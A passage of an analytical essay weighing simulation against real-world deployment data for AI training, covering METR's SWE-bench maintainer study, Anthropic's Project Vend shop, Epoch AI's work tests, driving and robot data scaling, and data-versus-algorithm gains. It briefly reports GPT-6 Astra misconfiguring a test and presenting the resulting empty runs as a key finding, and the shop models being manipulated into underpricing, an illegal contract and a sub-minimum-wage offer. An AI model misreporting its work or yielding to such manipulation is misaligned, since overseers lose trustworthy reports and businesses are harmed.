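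Mises and Hayek were also arguing against replacing the market, whereas a model running one shop would work inside it and could look up prices. Hayek argued that prices summarise much of what other people know, so a newcomer can use a great deal of scattered knowledge without having to gather it. Reed's argument is therefore more convincing against a laboratory that hopes to simulate a whole economy than against one that wants to train a model to run a shop.

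### Three replies to the market argument

One reply is that builders can model people from their past behaviour. Shops already forecast this way, and someone who has seen ten price rises reduce coffee sales can make a fair guess about the eleventh. Such forecasts are less reliable for less familiar products and when people respond to one another, as in Reed's games of Twilight Imperium, where players form alliances. Unlike in Go, good play in games with several players who can cooperate depends on knowing the other players.

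Another reply is that practice needs only an approximate simulation. The formula for GRPO, the training method that compares a group of attempts at one task, supports this. Suppose a simulator reports *a* × *r*ᵢ + *b* instead of the true reward *r*ᵢ, where *a* is positive. Each attempt's advantage is then:

*A*ᵢ = (*a* × *r*ᵢ + *b* − *a* × mean − *b*) / (*a* × standard deviation) = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

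Errors in a simulation are harmful when they change which action looks best. If a simulated shop's customers all spend twice as much as real ones, a model still learns the same lessons. But suppose that checking whether customers qualify for a discount costs the shop $1 per customer in lost trade, and that every false claim it accepts costs $20. Checking pays if more than 5% of customers lie. If the builders assume that 1% lie and the true figure is 20%, the model learns to trust everyone, which costs $4 per customer instead of $1. What it learned about other tasks, such as ordering stock, may still be sound. Finding the error requires real customers, but a few hundred would easily be enough to tell 1% from 20%.

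The last reply is that human entrepreneurs also start without the data. Reed could answer that restaurant owners have at least spent decades living among potential customers, and this point has some force. Reed could also answer that customers choose the winners, so a restaurant's success is little evidence of its owner's foresight. But this partly undermines Reed's own case, because if nobody can foresee what customers want, a model that can't either is no worse than a person. It only has to try things, watch the results and adjust as well as a person does.

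The market argument supports a narrower conclusion than Reed's. When success depends on how people react to something new, even the best model must try it on real people, which a laboratory cannot do in advance. Testing the price of a sandwich this way may take days, while testing a pension may take decades. The argument therefore supports the local claim, but it supports the rate claim only for work where people's reactions come slowly.

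### The data that a simulation needs

Simulations also need real data. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that accurate simulation takes a lot of it. The simulated workplaces that researchers have built partly support this. The listings in EchoStay, Microsoft's copy of a holiday-letting site, came from real lettings, and the language model that simulated websites for DreamGym had first trained on recorded steps.

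How much data a simulation needs depends on how accurate it has to be. Suppose its builders want to know whether a new menu in the window raises the share of passers-by who come in. A common rule for planning such a trial, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

people needed for each menu ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average share of people who come in, and *d* is the difference in that share between the menus. To detect a rise from 5% to 6%, the builders would have to watch about 8,300 people for each menu. A rise from 5% to 15% would take only about 140. The simulator can't replace these measurements, because it would only return what the builders had assumed. Lee is therefore right about accurate simulations, but a rough one that separates good decisions from bad ones can require far less measurement.

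If using AI changes the work, as Herbie Bradley argues, the builders may also have to repeat their measurements. Maier and colleagues call this kind of effect *performativity*, meaning that using a model changes the data it later receives. Their standard example is a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its users choose.

Deploying a model in an office could greatly change the work that remains, even if nobody's habits changed. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 30 hours a week matching invoices and 10 hours settling disputes with suppliers. A model handles 95% of the matching and 40% of the disputes correctly, or about 81% of the whole job, weighted by hours. Once the firm hands over the matching, only disputes remain, and the model's success rate on the remaining work is 40%. Builders who simulated the job in its original proportions would have put three quarters of their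 effort into matching invoices, which the model already did well.

New tasks are even harder to simulate. If suppliers start using AI to send hundreds of disputes a day, recordings of last year's office won't include them. Contact with customers could therefore give an AI laboratory a lasting advantage, but nobody has measured how quickly jobs change in this way, and Maier and colleagues leave performativity out of their main argument because the research is too preliminary. If an office took two years to change and the simulation's builders needed three months to update it, the simulation would usually be good enough. The builders could also study a few firms that adopted AI early to see what changes to expect.

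### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence about graders is *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the study behind Reed's remark that maintainers would reject almost half of the code that passes the SWE-bench tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

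Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than their pass rate on the tests.

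Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers and the tests judged the same code, so their disagreement is evidence of a poor grader. We can learn little about simulation from it, because the code was real and ran as it would anywhere. Better tests could catch changes that break something, and a model with a marking scheme might catch some of the bad style.

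The benchmark gave the models a single attempt, whereas a human contributor gets comments from the maintainers and tries again. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could solve many of the problems, and does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on the models' abilities. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore whether a change included its own tests, which made acceptance easier for the models.

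In METR's study, the share of code that maintainers accepted rose over time, but by about 10 percentage points a year less than SWE-bench scores did. Even that difference is uncertain, and it shrinks to about 4 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR counts only the models that were the best available on release. Reed reads the study as a sign that SWE-bench scores can rise without more of the code being acceptable. But on these figures, a laboratory that relied on the tests would have overestimated its models while still improving them. This is closer to the mild form of Goodhart's law than to the severe form that Reed's scenario requires.

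Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests submitted with a code change are meant to check that specific change, so they may fail a different solution that works. METR checked a small sample for this fault and found it in only 1 of 27 problems. Where this fault is common, training would reward a model for guessing what the original programmer did.

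METR expects that maintainers' standards may change as AI agents write and review more of the code. If they do, even a grader that matched today's maintainers perfectly would need correcting later. Bradley's point about changing tasks would then apply to software, the field where laboratories have the most data.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Shopkeeping is difficult because of the customers. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. It then worked with Anthropic on a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius for about a month in 2025. Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply.

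The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went much better. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools for research and for tracking stock and customers. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared. Anthropic did not train a model to run a shop for either phase. The improvement came from newer general models, more tools and better instructions, which is some evidence against the strong claim.

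But the owners did learn from running the real shop. In the first phase, Claudius had guessed at prices and delivery times when making offers to customers, and one of the most effective changes was an instruction to check them first. That lesson took only a few weeks of trading in one small shop, and people passed it to the model by rewriting its instructions instead of training it.

Profits in the simulation and the real shop are hard to compare because the stock, tools and customers differed. The real shop's failures are more informative. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large delivery of onions. Claudius and Seymour Cash, a second Claude model acting as chief executive, were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When somebody reported thefts, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an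 hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive.

Few people building a simulated vending business would have thought to include an onion contract. Anthropic gives this limit of simulation as part of its reason for opening the shop, remarking that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far". Some contact with customers can reduce the limit, since a builder who has heard about the onions can add many dubious contracts to the next version. The shop probably makes the problem look worse than it would be in most workplaces, because its customers were AI company employees who enjoyed tricking the AI that ran it, and Anthropic later invited reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* to try as well.

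The customers also changed. After months of pressing Claudius for discounts, the staff grew tired of it and moved on to other tricks, which helped the shop's finances. A simulation whose customers behave the same way throughout would leave out this change.

Other failures point to a poor grader in the model's earlier training. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training its models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Seymour Cash was supposed to impose discipline, and the number of discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, which would have looked like a success to anyone measuring only discounts. However, it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so the shop gave up the whole price instead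 of part of it.

This matters for simulated users, because builders often have language models play the customers. If these models have also learned to be agreeable, they may be more honest and patient than real people, and the model in training will rarely encounter anyone who exploits it. Builders can instruct some simulated customers to lie, but they need to know how many real customers lie and how they do it. A clean test would train one copy of a model on simulated customers and another on real ones, then compare how they perform with new real customers. Project Vend doesn't provide this comparison, since Anthropic did not train the model on the shop's sales.

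### Real tasks with human graders

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, and the staff know what a good result looks like. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the marks, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The two models are roughly level on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, so the index evidently doesn't measure something that matters at work.

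An earlier round in October included 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that work of this quality still counts as a failure, because a person would have to find and correct the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

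The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of good examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information, so more records of Epoch AI's charts might not have helped. It seems to have lacked practice with a grader that could tell a clear chart from a cluttered one. This is only an inference, since outsiders don't know what the models practised, and the test does not compare training in simulations with training on data from real-world deployment.

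Models can also improve at such work fairly quickly. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points between October and November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%.

The Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, shows a similar trend over a longer period. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best rate of acceptable work at 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% when the index began. Part of the increase came from better software around the newer models. The projects include architecture, animation and audio, where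 automatic tests can measure little of what a client wants. The low rate could therefore reflect poor automatic graders, too little practice on this kind of work, or both, but the rise shows that neither has stopped progress.

Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. In a simulated environment where a model grades the work, that preference would give the worse version the higher score, and training would then make such work more common.

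## Driving and robots as test cases

Engineers were training self-driving cars on real and simulated roads long before anyone tested whether a model could run a shop. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas. Driving is an easy case in some ways, because a crash is easy to recognize as a failure, most trips take minutes, and the rules of the road change slowly. But a simulator has to imitate the other people on the road, and the events that matter most are rare.

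### From a near miss to a training example

Suppose a driverless car comes round a bend and finds a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way in its lane. The developer can turn this event into training data as follows:

1. The car's software notices something unusual, such as hard braking, and saves the sensor recordings.
2. Staff or another model label what happened and what the car should have done.
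3. A simulator replays the event with changes, such as rain, dusk or a motorcyclist close behind.
4. The developer trains the driving model on these variations, mixed with older data to protect its other skills.
5. The new version drives through the variations and many unrelated tests before it goes into the cars.

Waymo (2026) built its current simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos. The simulator can follow a recorded drive up to a chosen moment, then generate what the car's sensors would have detected if the car had acted differently. It generates both camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light). Engineers can move other road users or use a text prompt to create a scene that no Waymo car has encountered, such as an elephant in the road.

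Labelling requires working out why the car chose badly. The carmaker Xiaomi's *DriveFoundry* (2026) divides the loss from a bad decision into two parts:

value lost = (best possible move − best move considered) + (best move considered − move chosen)

If the best possible move is worth 90 points, the best move the model considered is worth 80, and the move it chose is worth 60, the model lost 10 points by overlooking the best move and 20 by misjudging the moves it considered. Examples of the overlooked move would help reduce the first loss. Reducing the second loss requires comparisons between moves, including ones the car did not make. At Xiaomi, a language model helps draft the labels for these comparisons, and experts correct them.

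A simulator that learns from ordinary driving can also predict too few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested two existing simulators on 100 dashcam recordings that ended in a crash. Each simulator continued every recording from half a second before the impact. One produced a crash in only 9 cases and the other in only 12. In the rest, the cars typically slowed, vanished or stopped getting closer to each other. Ordinary driving data contains almost no crashes, partly because drivers get out of most dangerous situations in time.

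The researchers then trained their own simulator on ordinary driving and about 6,200 clips of real crashes. It predicted 86 of the 100 crashes, and wrongly predicted a crash in 8% of safe clips from similar footage. They also tested it on recordings from a van approaching a pedestrian dummy. Once the dummy had begun to cross, a planner using the new simulator chose to brake every time, while one using an older simulator did so 30% of the time. There were only six trials, but the result is encouraging for simulation. The simulator's gap came from the real data, and a few thousand recordings from other people's dashcams filled most of it, so no company had to wait for crashes involving its own cars.

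### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo and Tesla have taken different approaches to data. Waymo operates its own taxis with expensive sensors and relies heavily on simulation. Tesla sells cars to the public and gets data from its customers' driving, which covers far more real-world miles than Waymo's taxis do.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Main sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Who is responsible at the wheel | Nobody in the car | Usually the customer, who must watch and take over |
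| Where the cars drive themselves | Mapped areas of certain cities | Most roads |
| Real miles by early 2026 | Nearly 200 million, all driverless | About 7 billion, nearly all supervised |
| Usual sign of trouble | The car stops, drives badly or crashes | The customer takes over |

Waymo had also driven billions of miles in simulation by then. Tesla had about 35 times as many real miles, yet Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla did not start carrying paying passengers in Austin until June 2025, with an employee in each car. The miles driven by Tesla's customers were evidently not enough to put it ahead.

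The total number of supervised miles also overstates how much information they contain. When a customer takes over, Tesla learns that the customer was uneasy, but not whether the car would have crashed. In a driverless car, nobody takes over at the last second, so the record shows how the situation ended.

Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that by September 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo calculates this as an 82% reduction. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,030, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8.

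An independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin is an exception. Quartz (2026) adds that analysts consider Waymo's own data limited because the cars drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand.

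Tesla said in November 2025 that cars using its supervised software went about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. Tesla's figure reflects software and an attentive person working together, so it can't be compared with Waymo's.

No one can tell how much of Waymo's lead comes from simulation, either. The companies differ in sensors, maps, software, choice of roads and data, and any of these could explain the gap. To isolate the effect of data, a developer would have to train the same model for the same car on different amounts of data, then test every version on the same roads. Several groups have run this kind of comparison using recorded drives and simulators.

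### What more driving data buys

Tests on recorded drives measure how far the model's planned path is from the one the human driver took. In a simulator, the model steers, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

Researchers working with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto used up to 4 million recorded examples, or about 30,000 hours. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), they found that the error on recorded drives follows a power law in the number of examples *D*:

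error ∝ *D*^(−0.188)

Doubling the data cuts the error by about 12% (a factor of 2^(−0.188), or 0.88). Halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

At the chip company Nvidia, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Their curve has a floor. If the error after 16 hours counts as 1, the error after *h* hours is roughly:

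error = 0.543 + 1.358 × *h*^(−0.396)

By 8,192 hours the error is about 0.58, and even unlimited data could reduce it by only about another 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would take 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. But a larger model needed only about 3,000 hours to match the small model's performance at 8,192. Much of the apparent shortage of data was therefore due to the model being too small.

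Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, and increased model size, data and computing power together. They estimated that the best use of ten times as much computing power is a model about 4.3 times larger, trained on about 2.8 times as much data.

| Study | Gain on recorded drives | Result in a simulator |
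|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 12% less error per doubling of data | Safety gains slow between 200,000 and 700,000 examples |
| Naumann and colleagues | 2.6% less error from the last doubling | No gain after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Steady gains as model, data and computing power grow | Failures fall steadily too |

Naumann and colleagues tested only two motorway routes in the simulator, and the car left the road about once per kilometre no matter how much data they added. They attribute this partly to training the car to imitate human drivers, and imitation had the same weakness in Microsoft's simulated applications. Good drivers seldom drift off course, so more hours of their driving add few examples of how to recover. Practice in a simulator can supply many such examples.

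Baniodeh and colleagues got steadier results, but they also changed model size and computing power, so their study doesn't show the effect of data alone. They too used only miles driven by human safety drivers. All three studies therefore measure the value of watching people drive, not what a company learns when its own software makes a mistake on the road.

The choice of examples can matter more than their number. Zheng and colleagues picked two situations involving side roads that their model handled badly, and doubled the examples of each while keeping the total constant. The error in those situations fell by 9.7% to 16.9%. Quadrupling the examples reduced it by 22.8% to 32.9%. These changes took a few hundred or a few thousand examples, while an average gain of 12% from collecting data indiscriminately would have taken another two million.

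### Construction zones on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them, its second such pause that year. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) notes that the ban followed a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June and later software changes.

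The ban doesn't contradict the 82% figure, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, which excludes freeways, as it explained on its safety page in early 2026. Its cars could drive very well in town and still be dangerous at a freeway closure, even after 271 million miles of mostly successful driving.

The Waymo dataset that Baniodeh and colleagues used in 2025 already included both construction zones and freeways. Outsiders can't tell whether the cars had too few examples of construction zones on freeways, misread the cones or followed a plan that suited other roads. If too few examples were the problem, Zheng and colleagues' result suggests that Waymo could fix it cheaply by staging some closures on a test track and simulating thousands of variations.

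But someone has to know which closures to stage, and Waymo seems to have learned that from public roads. This somewhat supports the rate claim, since the loop had already had one chance to work after the earlier pause. It lends less support to the idea that progress requires huge amounts of deployment data, because the useful data came from a small number of failures.

### Why robots have no internet to learn from

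Language models could start from text that people had already written, but nobody kept a comparable record of what people do with their hands. A video of someone folding a shirt shows the movement, but not how hard the fingers pressed or what motor commands would make a robot do the same. Robots also have different arms and grippers, so recordings from one robot are only partly useful for another.

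Robot developers have far less data than language model developers. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour and that leading models train on at least 10 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 5 billion hours to get through. The start-up Generalist AI, which has one of the largest collections of robot data, reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of real object handling and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

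Companies are now making the missing record by hand. A reporter for Understanding AI watched men in China wearing virtual-reality headsets steer humanoid robots to open fridges and sweep up rubbish. Other firms film people at work and convert the videos into training data. Generalist AI found that its model, GEN-0, predicted the next movement more accurately as the data grew, with the improvement again following a power law. This is promising, but predicting movements well does not guarantee that a robot will finish the job.

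Simulation is cheaper, but it is harder to do well for robots than for driving, because a car mostly has to avoid touching things and most of a robot's work requires touching them. If a simulator is slightly wrong about how cloth slides, the robot may learn a grip that drops the shirt. Engineers try to close this physical sim-to-real gap by randomly varying friction, weight and lighting, so that the real values fall within the range the robot has practised on. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand for about 13,000 simulated years. The hand could then manipulate a real Rubik's Cube, but it finished only 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest.

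More recent work mixes simulated and real data. In March 2025 Nvidia said it had used human recordings to generate 780,000 simulated demonstrations for its robot model GR00T N1 in 11 hours. People would have needed about 6,500 hours to record as many. Training on both the simulated and the real demonstrations improved the model's performance by 40% over training on the real ones alone.

Some of the best evidence for learning on the job comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its model π\*0.6, released in November 2025, first imitated people and then practised on real robots. An operator took over when a robot made a mistake, and a second model learned to estimate how close the robot was to success at each moment. Training then favoured actions that raised the estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of jobs finished per hour and roughly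 halved the failures. Success rates exceeded 90% on most tasks, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

This fits the result in Nvidia's driving simulator, where more imitation training soon stopped helping. But π\*0.6 practised each job separately, and a home or factory contains thousands of jobs.

### A person at the controls

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel concludes that present AI learns far less efficiently than people do, and he doubts that the shortage of data is the real problem. He points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, so the robot's motors and cameras must be good enough for a lot of useful work. Yet AI systems still can't use them for complex, open-ended tasks, even after what he estimates to be millions of hours of demonstrations.

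One objection is that the operator has spent decades using human hands. Patel allows for such earlier experience in a similar example about driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, and Patel says that even if all 16 earlier years of life count as training, the total is at least a thousand times less than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Driving Tesla's 7 billion miles at 30 miles an hour would take 2,500 times as long, which fits Patel's estimate. The dataset in Waymo's scaling study is only about five times as large as the teenager's experience, although the models in that study were much simpler than a finished driving system. Patel's ratio therefore depends heavily on which miles count as necessary.

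For robots, the comparison supports Patel's argument. Generalist AI's 270,000 hours of recordings are almost three times as long as a teenager's waking life. A system that learned from recordings as efficiently as a teenager learns from experience would probably already have enough data.

But the teenager's hours differed in kind from recordings, which show somebody else's choices. Children choose what to pick up, feel its weight and see what happens when they drop it. Baniodeh and colleagues found a similar difference in driving data. Training on the paths of other vehicles helped their model predict its own car's path, but 10 miles of watching helped only as much as 2 or 3 miles of demonstration. A better algorithm and a better kind of data could both be part of the answer, and the success of π\*0.6 suggests that practice provides something recordings don't.

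With present methods, then, both cars and robots need a lot of data from the physical world, and simulation reduces the amount without eliminating the need. We can't use the scaling curves to predict how much data a future method would need, because each curve describes one way of learning. Simply enlarging Nvidia's driving model cut the data it needed by 63%, and automated researchers might find much bigger savings. Even a very efficient learner would need some experience on the road. A teenager who had driven only in town would still have to learn what a closed freeway lane looks like at night, but would probably need to see only one or two.

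## How much past progress came from better data

The contributions of data and methods are easier to separate in language models than in cars, because many past datasets and training recipes are public and anyone with enough computers can reuse them. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took an openly published recipe (a network design and its training settings) and a public collection of text. They then paired recipes with text from different years, such as an old recipe with new text or a new recipe with old text.

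Patel and Han trained these combinations with various amounts of computing power, up to 10^19 arithmetic operations. They compared the models using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't compare how well the models predicted text, because each had learned from different text. Test scores are noisier than prediction errors, so Patel and Han repeated runs from different random starting points.

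They report the results as gains in *compute efficiency*:

efficiency gain = computing needed with the old version / computing needed with the new version, for the same score

At a budget of 10^19 operations, six years of better text data reduced the operations a model needs to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced them by a factor of 3.7. The factor for data is 3.24 times as large.

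This ratio makes data look more dominant than it was, because efficiency gains multiply. The gain from data, a factor of 12.0, is about 3.6 doublings, and the gain from the recipe, a factor of 3.7, is about 1.9, so data supplied roughly two thirds of the doublings. Together they would make training about 44 times as efficient, an improvement of 1.9 times per year. The gains can reasonably be multiplied because neither depended much on the other. At a budget of about 3 × 10^18 operations, a sum of separate effects for the data and the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

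### What the experiment could not measure

Patel and Han studied only pretraining, and at a small scale. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That limit is ten million times the largest compute budget in Patel and Han's experiment.

Better filtering may matter less for large networks because they have capacity to spare, whereas in a small network every useless page takes the place of something useful. Strict filtering can even do harm, because it leaves so little text that the developer has to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, messier collection. Leading developers need especially large collections because, to get models that cost less to run, they train on up to 100 times as much text as would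 make the best use of the training budget.

The experiment also misses much of the benefit of newer recipes, because a lot of research went into fixing problems that arose as models grew, such as unstable training, insufficient memory and slow runs. Suppose a change saves nothing at 10^19 operations but stops a run a thousand times larger from failing. The experiment would show no efficiency gain (a factor of 1), even though the larger model could not be trained without the change. The 3.7 is therefore a poor guide to how much model research contributed to overall progress.

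The easy tests may also overstate the gain from better data. A filter that keeps pages resembling textbooks prepares a model for quiz questions, so some of the twelvefold gain could come from training on text that more closely matches the test.

### Who improved the data, and how

The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked in Reddit posts that had received enough upvotes. By 2025, public datasets such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole internet. Their makers also trained programs to predict which text would improve a model's performance, and used the predictions to choose what to keep.

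The twelvefold gain came mostly from machine-learning researchers collecting more text and selecting it better. It didn't require giving a model a job and recording how it did. Some deployment data may have got in, since people post AI answers online, but the researchers weren't looking for it. If anything, they came to rely less on people's reactions, since the 2019 dataset used Reddit votes to judge pages and the later ones used measurements of the model.

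Both sides of the dispute can use this result. It fits Reed's view that most past gains came from better data. If Reed is right, a laboratory with no new data would lose its main source of progress. Patel and Han raise a related worry about pretraining, that the stock of internet data is fixed and researchers can filter it only so many times. Synthetic data might extend the stock, but their experiment did not test this.

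Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, argued in an interview with Patel that many of the improvements look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error, training one model on each version of a dataset and comparing the results. Patel and Han agree that progress in data might therefore speed up a lot once AI does the research. The tests take little compute at Patel and Han's scale, where one data-centre chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish the largest run in about seven hours.

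Greenblatt's point is convincing for the kind of data in this experiment, though a filter chosen on small models may be wrong for large ones. It doesn't address Reed's main concern, because no filter can find records of shopkeeping that nobody made. But the experiment does show a weak step in arguments for deployment, since progress that came from data did not necessarily come from new contact with the world.

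### Other ways of dividing up the gains

Beren Millidge had proposed almost the same experiment a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and predicted that data would matter more. Millidge pointed out that Qwen3 performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same design. The comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3 was trained on more data as well as better data, and Millidge said the essay was based on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence.

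Millidge also meant a different kind of data: the expert-written answers, synthetic problems and copied websites that AI companies buy to teach models particular skills. Millidge compares a model trained this way to a child whose ambitious parents have coached them for one exam since birth. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from this work, as far as Millidge could tell.

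People make this data to order and no customer has to use the answers, so it is still not deployment data. Millidge expected the need for it to slow progress, because having experts cover every human skill would be extremely expensive and take a very long time. Millidge also thought this approach was unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that better data played a large part, and adds an explanation that the small experiment could not test. Some inventions save more computing the larger the model gets. In experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older network design, at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, a modern Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, so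 this is a very large extrapolation.

Most of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of text. Patel and Han's earliest recipe was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their figure of 3.7 leaves out the switch to Transformers, the biggest change.

Other estimates differ widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that algorithms improved efficiency by about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stayed the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three well-known estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year, but these don't separate the effect of data from that of algorithms. Epoch AI's best guess, which also covers training after pretraining, is 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

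| Estimate | What it counts | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes | Methods for pretraining small models | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Patel and Han, data | Public text for small models | 1.5 | 12 |
| Gundlach | Algorithms, at fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 17 |
| Patel and Han, both | Recipes and text together | 1.9 | 44 |
| Epoch AI | All training software, including data | 10 | 1,000,000 |

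A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, and Patel and Han's experiment accounts for between 5 and 6 of them. If Epoch AI's guess is right, the experiment leaves out most of the gain, and data's two-thirds share may not apply to what it leaves out. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, a doubling each year, the experiment would account for nearly all of the gain.

### What fast catch-up proves

Patel also infers the importance of data from how quickly rivals catch up with a leading model by training on its outputs, a technique called *distillation*. The rivals don't have the leader's code or know its methods, so Patel reasons that if training on the outputs closes most of the gap, the lead must have come largely from data.

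Distillation works. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and took 3% as much computing to train. Epoch AI also thinks distillation may help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek got close to OpenAI's o1 within months.

A model's outputs reflect everything its developer did. If the leading developer invents a better form of reinforcement learning and uses it to solve harder problems, a rival that trains on the solutions benefits from the invention without learning what it was. A rival could catch up this way whether the lead came from algorithms, computing power or better data, so the catch-up is weak evidence about which one mattered.

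The 3% figure also understates the full cost of distillation because it leaves out the cost of training the original model. And rivals could catch up somewhat without copying. If better software makes training three times as efficient each year, a company that starts six months late needs only 58% as much computing to reach the same level. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, it needs 32%. Testing Patel's inference would require comparing rivals that had the leader's outputs with similar rivals that didn't.

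Fast catch-up better supports a different claim, that a skill is easy to pass on once one model has it. If one developer's model learned from real customers how to run a shop, other developers' models could learn much of the skill from records of its work. That would make the shortage of real-world data less of an obstacle for the industry as a whole, but not for the first developer.

### Gains after pretraining

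In late 2026, two AI companies published figures that help separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

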